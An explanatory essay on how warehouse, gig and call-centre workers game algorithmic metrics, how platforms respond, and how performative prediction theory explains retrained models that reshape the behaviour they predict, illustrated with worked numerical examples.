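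In *Motivational spillovers from awards*, Gubler, Larkin and Pierce studied an award for good attendance that one of five industrial laundry plants introduced. Employees who had often been late became more punctual, but the change didn't last, and some workers gamed the eligibility rules. The award also weakened some employees' internal motivation. Miller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rewarding punctuality may not raise productivity.

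Monitoring can also have the opposite effect. In *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya who earned money directly for only some parts of their job. When the researchers made the monitor's activity more visible, without changing the pay or the monitoring technology, the workers did better on the parts that didn't directly earn them money. They may have expected good work to benefit them later, or been glad that someone was looking at it. The students with the coins did worse on the unpaid parts of their job, perhaps because they faced a check on one kind of mistake, whereas the Kenyan workers could see that someone was paying attention to their work.

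## How workers game the metrics and how firms respond

Workers can only game a metric if they have some idea of how the software calculates it, and Amazon doesn't always explain this to new warehouse staff. Cheon and Erickson interviewed one worker whose managers told him in his first week how many packages he had handled, and who went online to find out how they knew. Another assumed the computer tracked everything she did, until she moved to a job that managers had to log by hand.

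Workers learn much of what they know about the system from online forums, because fast work at isolated stations leaves little time to talk. Cheon spent two years on the fieldwork. She began reading the study's three forums, two on Reddit and one on Discord, in September 2020. She read them for two or three hours a week in the first year, and for at least 20 hours a week during two later periods of about two months each. Her 16 video interviews lasted 81 minutes on average. The interviewees had worked at Amazon for six months to five years, and none was a manager.

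These accounts show which tricks exist and how they work, but not how many workers use them. People who post on such forums probably know more tricks than most of their colleagues. Cheon had no access to the warehouses, so she never saw anyone use a trick. She and Erickson also suspect that interviewees kept quiet about some tricks that Amazon could easily block.

### Raising the rate in a warehouse

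Pickers follow routes that the software assigns. When the items on a route are far apart, some pickers log out of their scanners and wait about five minutes. The software gives the route to somebody else, and the picker logs back in and gets a new one, which is probably better. Suppose a picker could pick 250 items an hour on the bad route and 400 on an ordinary one. In half an hour, she would pick 125 items if she stayed on the bad route, but about 167 if she waited five minutes for an ordinary one.

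When a worker logs off for five minutes to avoid a bad route, the warehouse loses five minutes of her work and gains nothing, because a colleague still has to walk the route, and that colleague's rate falls. Amazon may not notice the lost time. Under the definition its lawyers gave in 2024, logged-off time counts as idle only once it adds up to 30 minutes, so five of these waits in a shift, or 25 minutes, might not count.

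Amazon's software normally makes a picker scan a container, the item's location and the item. One picker used the printer on her cart to copy the location and item barcodes, then scanned them all from one spot, which raised her rate sharply. She said that pickers who don't do this have to follow the computer's instructions and keep making the same trips back and forth. If she then collects the right items in a more sensible order, she spends less time walking, which benefits Amazon. But scanning copies skips a check that helps confirm the picker has gone to the right place, so Amazon might learn about a wrong item only when a customer complains.

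A stower described a trick for shelving ten copies of the same book. The standard method is to scan a copy, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf, and repeat with the next copy. Instead, he scans one copy and then the shelf, ten times over, and puts all ten copies on the shelf together. He called this a way to look fast, but it may also make him faster. If the standard method takes 10 seconds a book, and he needs 3 seconds for each pair of scans and 15 to shelve the pile, he finishes in 45 seconds instead of 100.

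Amazon benefits from this as long as he counts correctly. If he scans ten times but shelves nine books, the system will list a copy that isn't there, and a picker may waste time looking for it. In France, scanning this fast could also have set off Amazon's indicator for scans less than 1.25 seconds apart.

Pickers can also change the order of their work. One picker starts with small items, such as a large batch of chocolate bars, so that her rate is high before she turns to the popcorn machines. If she still picks everything by the end of the shift, her rate for the day is the same and Amazon loses nothing. She benefits because her rate is displayed all day, and a manager is less likely to question her while it is high. Reordering does harm if she runs out of time and a colleague has to pick the heavy items.

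### Getting a break

Other tricks gain workers a few minutes' rest. An Amazon stower who needs the toilet can ask the person at the next station to stow an item for him after two or three minutes, before the gap in his log attracts attention. Amazon loses the 30 seconds or so that the neighbour takes to walk over and gets a slightly false record, though the item does get stowed. The stower doesn't have to explain his toilet break. Since Amazon relaxed its time-off-task rule, he may need the trick only to avoid a warning for idle time.

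Pickers found that time spent with a menu open on their screen doesn't count towards the gap since their last scan, so some open the menu before going to the toilet. Scheduled breaks run from the last scan before the break to the first scan after it. One worker gets two items ready beforehand, scans one as the break starts and scans the other on returning, so that preparing an item doesn't use up part of the break.

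These tricks mostly restore rest that people need. Amazon has a better case against workers who used a fake GPS app to clock in by phone before arriving or after leaving, because it paid them for time they didn't work. Breaking rules openly is also riskier. One interviewee knew people whom Amazon fired immediately after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in.

Cheon and Erickson don't expect Amazon to act against most of the tricks, because the tricks largely serve its interest in high productivity rates. The stower's pile of books serves that interest. The picker who logs out to avoid a bad route also raises her recorded rate, but the warehouse gets less work done.

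### Work games

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), the sociologist Michael Burawoy offered an explanation for why workers put so much effort into beating a system their employer designed. He had worked in a factory where machine operators earned a bonus for output above a quota, and they improvised tools and sped up their machines to reach it. They called this "making out". Burawoy found that he worked hard at it because it relieved the boredom and he wanted to win, and that the extra money couldn't explain his effort.

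Burawoy called such contests work games and argued that they bind workers to the employer's goals. An operator trying to beat the quota has, for the moment, accepted it. He feels he is outwitting the system while he produces more for the company.

Cheon and Erickson apply this idea to Amazon. They count most of the tricks as both resistance and consent, because a worker who scans printed barcodes deceives the software to reach the rate the company wants. Sitting on a box where breaks aren't allowed is a more passive version, in which the worker breaks a rule unnoticed but keeps up her rate. They don't count clocking in with a false location or hiding in the toilets as part of the game, because these workers are avoiding the work altogether.

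The comparison with Burawoy's factory is imperfect because his operators could earn a bonus and, in his account, consent mattered more than fear. Amazon's warehouse workers get no such bonus and may face a warning, so they may use the same tricks out of fear. The interviews contain some evidence for both explanations. Cheon and Erickson describe the stower with the books as proud of his method, while the picker with the printer said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate. Researchers could distinguish the motives by watching whether workers who are safely above the target keep trying to improve their score, which would suggest they enjoy the game, or slow down, which would suggest fear.

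### Declining low offers

Gig workers are usually free to decline a job, and some try to raise their pay this way. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver declined a delivery from the American company DoorDash, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which had 40,000 members by the time Bloomberg News published *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). The group urged members to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. Levy declined about 99% of his offers.

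An informal test suggests that drivers who choose which offers to take earn much more than those who accept every one. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports the results, which came from another Facebook page. Each group averaged a little over nine hours of work.

| | Accepted everything | Chose offers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay per hour | $12.41 | $21.15 |
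| Gross pay per mile | $0.68 | $1.26 |
| Miles per hour, calculated from these figures | about 18 | about 17 |
| Hourly pay after costs of 57.5 cents a mile | about $2 | about $11.50 |

The 57.5 cents is the standard rate the US tax authority let drivers deduct per mile. Many drivers have lower costs, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. The two groups may also have worked in different places or at different times, which could explain part of the gap.

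Even a careful version of this test wouldn't show that declining deliveries raises pay for drivers as a group. Suppose four deliveries pay $4, $4, $10 and $10. If two drivers split them evenly, each earns $14. If one driver takes only the $10 deliveries, she earns $20 and the other earns $8, but the total is still $28. The total rises only if DoorDash has to pay more to get someone to take the $4 deliveries.

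Members of #DeclineNow say that they have increased pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. A driver later told the Asbury Park Press (2024) that his base pay, which excludes tips and bonuses, had typically been $3 an order when he started and was now $2 on about 85% of deliveries, though it still rose as more drivers declined an order. If his experience is typical, declining orders can raise the pay for a particular delivery, but it didn't stop DoorDash from lowering its starting offers. DoorDash replied that drivers should also count tips and promotions, and that they average more than $25 an hour while on a delivery, a figure that excludes the time they spend waiting for orders.

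Joint refusals are hard to sustain because declining an offer makes it more valuable, and any one driver gains by accepting what the others have declined. #DeclineNow suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator says she suspended hundreds. Amy Lee, a driver in Texas, agrees that being selective pays but objected to the bullying and to applying one minimum everywhere, since costs and the supply of orders vary by area. Dubal, the law professor who studies ride-hailing drivers, told Bloomberg News that shaming may be part of why such campaigns work at all. She added that companies can pay bonuses to attract new drivers who haven't heard of the campaign.

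A legal minimum has had a clearer effect. Average pay for delivery workers in New York City rose from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour under the city's minimum pay rule, according to the *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department says that Uber Eats and DoorDash responded by redesigning their apps to make tipping harder, and that tips fell by more than $550 million.

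### False locations and well-timed pauses

Some tactics harm the platform or its customers much more than declining an offer does. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers of food and grocery delivery platforms who had seen couriers fake their GPS location to get orders or payments. A courier who appears to be outside a restaurant but is two miles away takes the order from someone who could have delivered it sooner. Earlier research by Heiland found that couriers also faked their location to work outside their assigned zones without a penalty.

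Whether working for several apps harms customers depends on how a driver does it. A driver who compares two offers and declines the worse one lowers her acceptance rate on one app, but no customer waits much longer. If she accepts both and the drop-offs are in opposite directions, one customer gets cold food. Levy and Kanelopoulos both worked for several platforms and tried different ways to earn the most from them.

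Pausing an app can improve the service. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports that, according to couriers in China, the system could assign them up to 12 orders in some circumstances. Some couriers switched off new assignments to avoid orders they didn't want, but one did it because he had too many to deliver on time. Pausing protected his record and made the customers he already had more likely to get their meals on time.

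Uber drivers in Australia switched the app off and on to confuse the algorithm and phoned customers for information the app didn't show them, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, a summary of research by McDaid, Andon and Free.

### Switching off together

Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, which raises fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. Drivers can therefore create a shortage by all switching off their apps, then come back to collect the higher fare. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a 2019 television report, described this at an airport near Washington, DC. Between 120 and 150 drivers waited in a parking lot there, and several times a night they switched off their apps for a minute or two. One driver in Youn and Theodorou's *Lyft says drivers tampering with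 surge pricing could be booted* (2019) says that the drivers switched off five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge came to $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with two drivers to show when drivers earn more by going offline to trigger surge pricing. Suppose the normal fare is $20 and there are 1.5 customers on average. If both drivers stay online, each has a 75% chance of getting a passenger and earns $15 on average. If one goes offline, the surge reaches a third of its maximum. The driver who stayed online is certain to get a passenger at that fare, while the other returns and gets one half the time. If both go offline, the surge reaches its maximum, and they return and share the customers equally.

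| Maximum surge | Both stay online | One switches off: online driver | One switches off: offline driver | Both switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $15 each | $23 | $11.50 | $21.75 each |
| $18 | $15 each | $26 | $13 | $28.50 each |
| $36 | $15 each | $32 | $16 | $42 each |

With a maximum surge of $9, each driver earns more by staying online, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both switched off. At $18, a driver earns more by switching off only if the other does too, so the result depends on trust. At $36, each driver earns more by switching off, whatever the other does. Trust was probably easier to build in one parking lot, where drivers could talk and see who was leaving with a passenger, than among 40,000 members of a Facebook group.

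Uber introduced a low cap on the surge at the airport, but Schröder and colleagues argue that caps are ineffective, even though the table seems to show that a low one would solve the problem. If many passengers give up when fares rise, a driver who helps cause a big surge risks having no customer, and a cap reduces that risk. Their price data from June 2019 support their doubts. After Uber capped airport fares, they still jumped repeatedly in the evenings, always by the same amount and with no apparent link to the number of passengers landing. The researchers suggest more shared rides or better public transport, which would make passengers less dependent on the drivers in the lot.

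They also collected prices for 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar patterns at six other places, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two parts of New York. The price data don't show how many drivers were online, so they can't prove that drivers caused these surges.

The drivers at the airport got higher fares for those trips, but the practice didn't change what Uber or Lyft normally paid. Lyft said such behaviour could lead to deactivation. Uber told Youn and Theodorou that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

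Drivers also strike openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported a Valentine's Day strike by Uber, Lyft and delivery drivers at ten US airports over pay, safety and deactivations. But a strike can cost a platform little. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost his company about 13,000 in lost orders, which he called "peanuts". Managers worried more about damage to their company's reputation with customers and investors. Strikes can succeed, however. The couriers in Delhi switched off their accounts until their pay rose, though it may have helped that they made a specific demand about a recent pay cut.

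### Calls that look good on paper

Call-centre agents can often lower their average call time by choosing how a call ends. Suppose an agent takes nine calls of 5 minutes and one of 20, for an average of 6.5 minutes. If she transfers the difficult caller after 2 minutes, her average falls to 4.7. The caller then has to explain the problem again to a colleague, who spends at least 20 minutes on it, so the company pays for more minutes and the customer is less happy. Hanging up early also lowers her average, but the caller has to phone back. Agents can also avoid the next call by staying in the status for finishing paperwork.

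Agents can also manipulate their customer survey scores. If 70 of an agent's 100 callers are satisfied and all 100 answer the survey, she scores 70%. If she keeps half of the dissatisfied callers from getting the survey, perhaps by transferring them first, her score rises to 82% even though the number of satisfied callers hasn't changed.

Automatic scoring makes some of these tricks harder, because software that reads every transcript can flag every unexplained transfer. It also gives agents a reason to say things that will score well. An agent who suspects the software scores empathy can say "I understand how frustrating that must be" on every call. This takes about two seconds and may earn the same mark as real concern. The phrase is harmless to a caller with a billing question, but someone whose husband has just died may find it insulting.

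Some agents change how they treat callers without deceiving anyone. The Kaiser nurse held back from comforting a dying woman because she feared a lower score, and this kept the call short, which the metric rewards. Checks for false transfers or early hang-ups would not flag that call.

### How delivery platforms respond

Between July 2023 and April 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews with 17 delivery platform managers about how they deal with gaming. The managers had worked for ten platforms between them, in areas such as machine learning, pricing and operations, and five had recently left. The interviews are valuable because companies rarely let outsiders study this, but ten of the 17 managers came from the same platform.

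Managers said they often discovered gaming by luck, sometimes a week or two after it began. They might notice that a courier had completed an implausible number of orders, or that several customers had complained about the same person. Then they had to work out how the courier had done it. One company checked suspicious locations by looking at whether the courier's phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network and how strong the signal was.

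The platform had to pay restaurants for food they had already prepared when a customer cancelled, and some couriers exploited this with a restaurant's help. A courier would pose as a customer, order a meal, collect it and cancel the order. The platform paid the restaurant, which gave the courier a share. Managers found that such schemes became more common when the company introduced a new bonus or special offer.

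| What workers did | How platforms responded |
|---|---|
| Rejected orders until the fee rose | One platform capped the fee at £45 in at least some places, and told the customer that no rider was available after 15 minutes of rejections |
| Marked orders as delivered without delivering them | Couriers had to enter a two-digit code from the customer |
| Shared, rented or duplicated accounts | The app checked couriers' faces at intervals |
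| Faked their location | New versions of the app blocked known methods, and one platform planned a code for couriers to scan at the restaurant |
| Stopped work together | Software reduced the number of restaurants on offer, so that fewer customers faced a long wait |

Punishments usually got harsher with each offence. One manager described a notice, then a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one. Another company blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as its system flagged them, which could also cost them a bonus, and a manager there said gaming fell sharply. These punishments were meant to make cheating unprofitable. For example, if a false delivery gains a courier £5 and a three-hour block costs her £36 in lost earnings, cheating becomes unprofitable once the company catches about one case in seven, though a wrongly flagged courier also loses £36.

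Companies don't always want to stop workers from gaming the metrics. One manager said his employer had known about a lot of fraud in 2015 and 2016, but nobody cared because the business was growing. Another described a continuing conflict between staff with targets for stopping fraud and country heads with targets for growth. A company may therefore ignore a trick for years and then start blocking people for it.

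One manager said that fraud in a healthy business would average less than 1%. A manager at another company said couriers had marked about 2% of orders as delivered when the customer hadn't received them, and that wider use of the code cut this to a tenth. Some of the original 2% may have been orders that customers falsely reported missing to get a refund, which the code also makes harder. These figures are managers' recollections from interviews and don't include the number of couriers responsible.

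### Does gaming make the system stricter?

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers can strengthen the system they resist. A courier who uses a loophole often enough for managers to notice has, in effect, tested the software for free. The company then closes the loophole with a new rule that applies to everyone. For example, some couriers faked their location, which led to closer tracking of colleagues who had never done so.

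The interviews support the claim that platforms close loopholes. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that workers have less and less room to manoeuvre, but the interviews don't show this. Managers complained that whenever they blocked one method, couriers found another, and one manager compared it to a game of cat and mouse. Nobody measured couriers' pay or freedom before and after each change. Some of the new rules may barely affect honest couriers. Few ordinary deliveries pay close to £45, so that cap would mostly affect people who were pushing up the price. The two-digit code takes an honest courier a few extra seconds on each order, but gives her some protection if a customer falsely claims that the food never came.

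A firm's response also depends on what it thinks workers are doing. The managers treated fake locations as gaming and undelivered food as fraud, and added new controls in response to both. They recognised a strike as a protest about pay, and some were willing to negotiate. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore suggest that open collective action may get more for workers than private tricks, even though a strike costs the platform little. A trick can raise one courier's pay without negotiation, but it gives the company no reason to raise other couriers' pay.

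### Should firms keep the rules secret?

Secrecy is a simple defence against gaming, because workers can't easily exploit a rule they don't know. DoorDash also defends it as fair. Before a driver accepts a delivery, the app shows only a guaranteed minimum, which may leave out part of the tip. A driver might accept an offer of $13 and later find that it paid $20. The company told drivers in 2019 that withholding the full amount would give more of them a chance at high-value deliveries.

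Hiding large tips also helps DoorDash fill badly paid orders. A driver writing in Fortune (2023) pointed out that many customers tip little or nothing, and that experienced drivers would normally refuse their orders. If any low offer might include a large hidden tip, more drivers will accept low offers. Hiding tips could both fill these orders and spread the good ones around, because it makes it harder for every driver to judge what a job is worth.

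VICE describes how drivers got around this secrecy by installing an old version of DoorDash's app on a cheap Android phone, which let them see the full amount before they accepted. The method was complicated and they had to repeat it every time they opened the app, so it favoured drivers with patience and technical skill. Amazon's workers likewise worked out what the scanners measured and shared what they learned online. Cheon and Erickson conclude that keeping a system opaque doesn't stop workers from trying to understand it.

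Secrecy can also affect people who don't want to cheat. Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) followed freelancers on an online labour platform that had introduced a rating with hidden criteria to distinguish better between them. Freelancers felt controlled by the rating but couldn't tell how to satisfy it. Some experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others used the platform less. Their reactions depended on how well they had been doing, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had recently fallen. The platform loses work when a good freelancer turns down a new client to protect her score, even though she isn't gaming the rating.

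Uber drivers had a dashboard that marked their driving with green ticks, amber dots or red crosses, but many in McDaid's research didn't know what would happen if they kept getting red crosses. A driver who wants to improve needs to know, for example, which corner she took too fast and whether it matters.

A firm can tell workers what it expects of them and still keep its detection methods secret. Explaining exactly how a platform uses phone signals to spot a false location would help people who fake one, and an honest courier doesn't need that information to do her job. She does need to know that lateness counts against her, and whether time spent waiting for the kitchen counts as lateness. The two-digit code doesn't depend on secrecy, because although every courier knows how it works, she normally has to get the code from the customer.

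McDaid goes further and argues that platforms should involve workers in choosing the measures, because workers know which parts of the job they can control. This would also let dishonest workers see the rules early. But the drivers with old Android phones worked out the rules without being consulted, while the drivers who would have used the information to improve still have to guess.

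## When the system learns from behaviour it caused

Each time engineers refit a learned model that sets targets, they train it on behaviour that the previous version helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies where this cycle leads. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Strategic classification, in which people alter their own data to get a favourable classification, is a special case, but a prediction can also change the outcome when nobody is seeking a favourable classification.

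Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some public forecast can still come true if a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For example, if a platform forecasts that none of its couriers will work on Friday night, 80% might turn up in the hope of high pay. If it forecasts that all of them will, perhaps only 30% do. If turnout falls steadily between the two, a forecast of about 53% comes true.

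### A score that changes the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a biased coin, but the example also works with warehouse pickers. Suppose half of a warehouse's pickers have a good record and half have a bad one. Without any scoring, 70% of those with a good record meet next week's target, and 30% of the others do. The warehouse then trains a model to predict each picker's chance of meeting the target, and gives easier routes to pickers with higher scores. Each ten-point increase in a picker's score raises her actual chance by two points.

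X is 1 for a good record and −1 for a bad one. The model's score is ½ + θX, where θ is the only number that training can adjust. The picker's real chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ measures how much her record matters by itself and ε measures how strongly the score affects the result. Both μ and ε are 0.2.

The distribution map, written D(θ), gives the data that results from deploying each possible model. For example, it links θ = 0.2 to a warehouse where 74% of pickers with a good record and 26% of the others meet the target. An employer normally doesn't know this map and sees only the results of the models it has tried.

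Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is one picker's record and result, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model was about her. Here the loss is the squared difference between her score and her result, where the result is 1 if she met the target and 0 if she didn't. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss on fixed data. In performative risk, θ affects both the prediction and the data.

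Retraining means finding the model that best fits the data produced by the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its use produces. For the pickers, the best fit to the latest data is μ + εθₜ. A model trained on data from before the scoring has θ = 0.2, and retraining moves it to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, converging on the stable value μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. Here that risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

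| Model | θ | Score (good record / bad record) | Real chance (good record / bad record) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before scoring began | 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% / 26% | 74.8% / 25.2% | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's scores are exactly right on average, while the optimal model's scores are off by almost seven points for everyone. The optimal model still has a lower error because it exaggerates the difference between the two groups, which sends even more of the easier routes to pickers with a good record. This makes the results more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so a model can lower its error by making people more predictable.

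The warehouse gains nothing from this, because half of all pickers meet the target in every row of the table and only the split between the two groups changes. If managers instead gave the easier routes to pickers with low scores, ε would be −0.2, and under the stable model 66.7% and 33.3% of the two groups, respectively, would meet the target. More of the struggling pickers would succeed, but the model's error would be 0.222, higher than in any row of the table.

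Neither stability nor optimality measures workers' welfare, since the loss counts only prediction errors. An employer could add injuries or exhaustion to the loss, but it would have to measure them first.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, γ, as the model moves away from its best setting. It must also be smooth, so that a small change in the data or the model changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. Finally, people must not react too strongly. The distance between the data produced by two models can be at most ε times the distance between the models, and ε must be less than γ/β. (The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's" distance, which measures how much of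 one set has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.)

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the pickers this factor is 0.2, so a distance of 0.05 shrinks to at most 0.01 after one round and 0.002 after two. After a few updates, the model of a firm in this position barely changes.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome flips as soon as the prediction crosses one half. Something similar could happen on a platform that forecasts courier shortages. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more brings out enough couriers to prevent a shortage, while a lower forecast leaves too few. After a night with a shortage, the retrained model predicts 100%, so couriers turn up and there is no shortage. After the next retraining it predicts 0%, and the shortage returns. The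 forecast with the lowest error is exactly 50%, even though that forecast always prevents the shortage.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research showing that, under the standard assumptions of strategic classification, stable points also cease to exist once a fraction of people don't react to the rule. A workforce that includes newcomers who haven't heard of the rule would fit that description.

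Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad for the firm. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this distance is often too large for the guarantee to be useful. They construct a case, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining still converges but the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

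Their case is abstract, but the same formulas could describe a scheduling system. Let θ run from −1, when all shifts are in the morning, to 1, when all are in the evening. Couriers rearrange their lives to fit the schedule, but only three-quarters of the way, so their availability is z = 0.75θ. The platform's profit, in suitable units, is θz − θ²/2. The first term is the gain from matching the schedule to couriers' availability, and the second is the cost of a lopsided schedule.

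| Schedule (θ) | Couriers' availability (z) | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the platform schedules every shift in the evening, its profit is 0.25. Its data then shows courier availability at 0.75, and the best schedule for that availability is also 0.75, with a predicted profit of 0.28. But the couriers' availability changes again under the new schedule, and profit falls to 0.14. Each later update looks like an improvement on the current data but lowers profit further. Retraining ends with an even split of shifts, which is the worst schedule available and makes no profit.

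Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces always confirms it. A firm can check from its own records whether a model is stable, but it can't tell whether a different model would do better without finding out how people would respond to it. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map, then choosing the model that does best on the estimate. In a workplace, that would mean trying different scores, schedules or targets on the staff.

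### Learning, steering and performative power

A firm can reduce its model's error by learning, which means fitting the current data better, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour the model predicts more accurately. If the warehouse replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the error on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Once the new scores have changed who gets the easier routes, the error falls to 0.1833, so the whole benefit comes from steering.

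How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that it could cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is participant u's data now, z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. If a platform could change its bonus rules in three ways that would alter couriers' working week by one, two and five hours on average, its power over their hours would be five, the largest of the three effects. Increases and decreases count the same. Someone who can test only one of the three changes still learns that the power is at least as large as the effect of that change.

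Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain from steering. An ordinary model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP higher than the optimal model's, where L is how quickly the loss can change as the data changes. So a firm with no performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has. A firm with a lot of power may still gain nothing from steering, because it may have no use for it or may not try it.

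They then use a model of strategic classification to work out what makes a firm powerful, and find that personalisation increases its power. Suppose five pickers naturally work at 80, 88, 92, 96 and 104 items an hour, and each would speed up by at most five items an hour to reach a target. With one target for everybody, the employer can raise the average by at most 1.2 items, for example by setting the target at 97, which moves the picker at 92 by five and the picker at 96 by one. With a separate target for each picker, it can raise all five by five items, and so the average by five. Software that computes individual targets therefore gives an employer more power over its staff even if the rewards stay the same.

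Outside options reduce a firm's power over its workers. If a job is worth £500 a week to a courier and her next best choice is worth £460, she will put up with at most £40 worth of extra effort before she leaves. If we measure the firm's power by how much the changes it can make to her work would cost her, that power is at most £80. The limit is twice £40 because the firm might switch her from one way of working that costs her £40 to a completely different one that also costs her £40.

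Competition can remove performative power entirely. In Hardt and colleagues' model of two firms that offer perfect substitutes, neither has any once both have settled on their best strategy. A firm that demanded more than its rival would lose everyone to that rival, and a firm that demanded less would make a loss. In a similar result from economics, two sellers of identical goods are enough to bring the price down to cost.

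Participants in the model know both firms' rules, always choose the better offer and lose nothing by switching. Labour markets rarely meet these conditions. A courier with two apps open comes fairly close. But a driver who has earned a high status on one platform would have to start again on the other, and she may not know exactly how either one scores her. A warehouse worker who changes employer may face a longer commute and weeks without pay, so she may stay even if a rival's targets are much gentler.

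The number of employers also matters less if they act together. Hardt and colleagues show that colluding firms can regain the power of a monopoly. They suggest a way to measure performative power from how websites arrange content, but they don't test any of these results on workers.

### Delivery deadlines in China

The best-known workplace example of the cycle comes from food delivery in China. On 8 September 2020 the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". The original post on the social network Weibo alone drew 3.16 million views, according to Chuang (2020), which published an English translation. Caixin Global (2020) described a "vicious cycle" at the two main platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Their software kept adapting to new data, so riders who raced to meet a deadline got a shorter one next time. Striking Meituan drivers also complained about shorter delivery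 times, and said the app's map showed far shorter distances than other online maps did, according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*.

A simple model shows how deadlines could shrink without anyone deciding to shorten them. Suppose the platform sets each deadline at the average time that riders recently took for the same trip. Riders lose money when they are late, so they try to arrive early. With a deadline of 40 minutes they average 38, and with a deadline of 35 they average 34. At 30 minutes they have no time left to save, so they average 30. Starting at 40 minutes, the deadline falls to 38, then 36.4, then 35.1, and eventually settles at 30.

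A deadline of 30 minutes is performatively stable. It looks like an excellent prediction because riders who face it take 30 minutes on average. But they have to hurry all day to achieve that average, and about half of all deliveries could still be late. If some riders save a minute by riding the wrong way down a one-way street, the platform's records may show only a faster trip. Unlike workers who hold back under the ratchet effect, these riders speed up, because each faces a penalty for being late today and has little influence on the average.

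Deadlines can also get shorter for reasons other than riders' speed. An opinion article in Beijing Review credits "all-around inputs" over three years with cutting delivery times in China by ten minutes. If better dispatching explained the whole cut, riders would spend less time waiting and taking detours but would travel no faster. The platforms could check this from their location data. Better dispatching and faster riding may well both have contributed, and riders' complaints can't show how much of the ten minutes came from each.

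The companies responded within about a day of the Renwu report. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me promised not to punish riders with good records for late deliveries, and that Meituan promised an eight-minute "buffer" so riders could slow down in traffic. Customers also got an option to wait five more minutes, which Masters of Media's *Help the food delivery couriers out* (2020) called controversial.

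Whether a buffer lasts depends on how engineers apply it. If a platform in the example raised the deadline once from 30 to 38 minutes and then carried on refitting as before, the next three deadlines would be 36.4, 35.1 and 34.1 minutes, and almost half of the extra time would be gone. The buffer would last if the platform added eight minutes after every refit, or if it stopped penalising riders who were up to eight minutes late, which would give them less reason to hurry.

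In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other government bodies told platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm", but to "take the middle" and relax deadlines where appropriate. Basing deadlines on the middle of riders' times instead of the fastest would make them easier to meet, but wouldn't necessarily stop them from getting shorter. The deadline in the example is already an average, and it still shortens by ten minutes.

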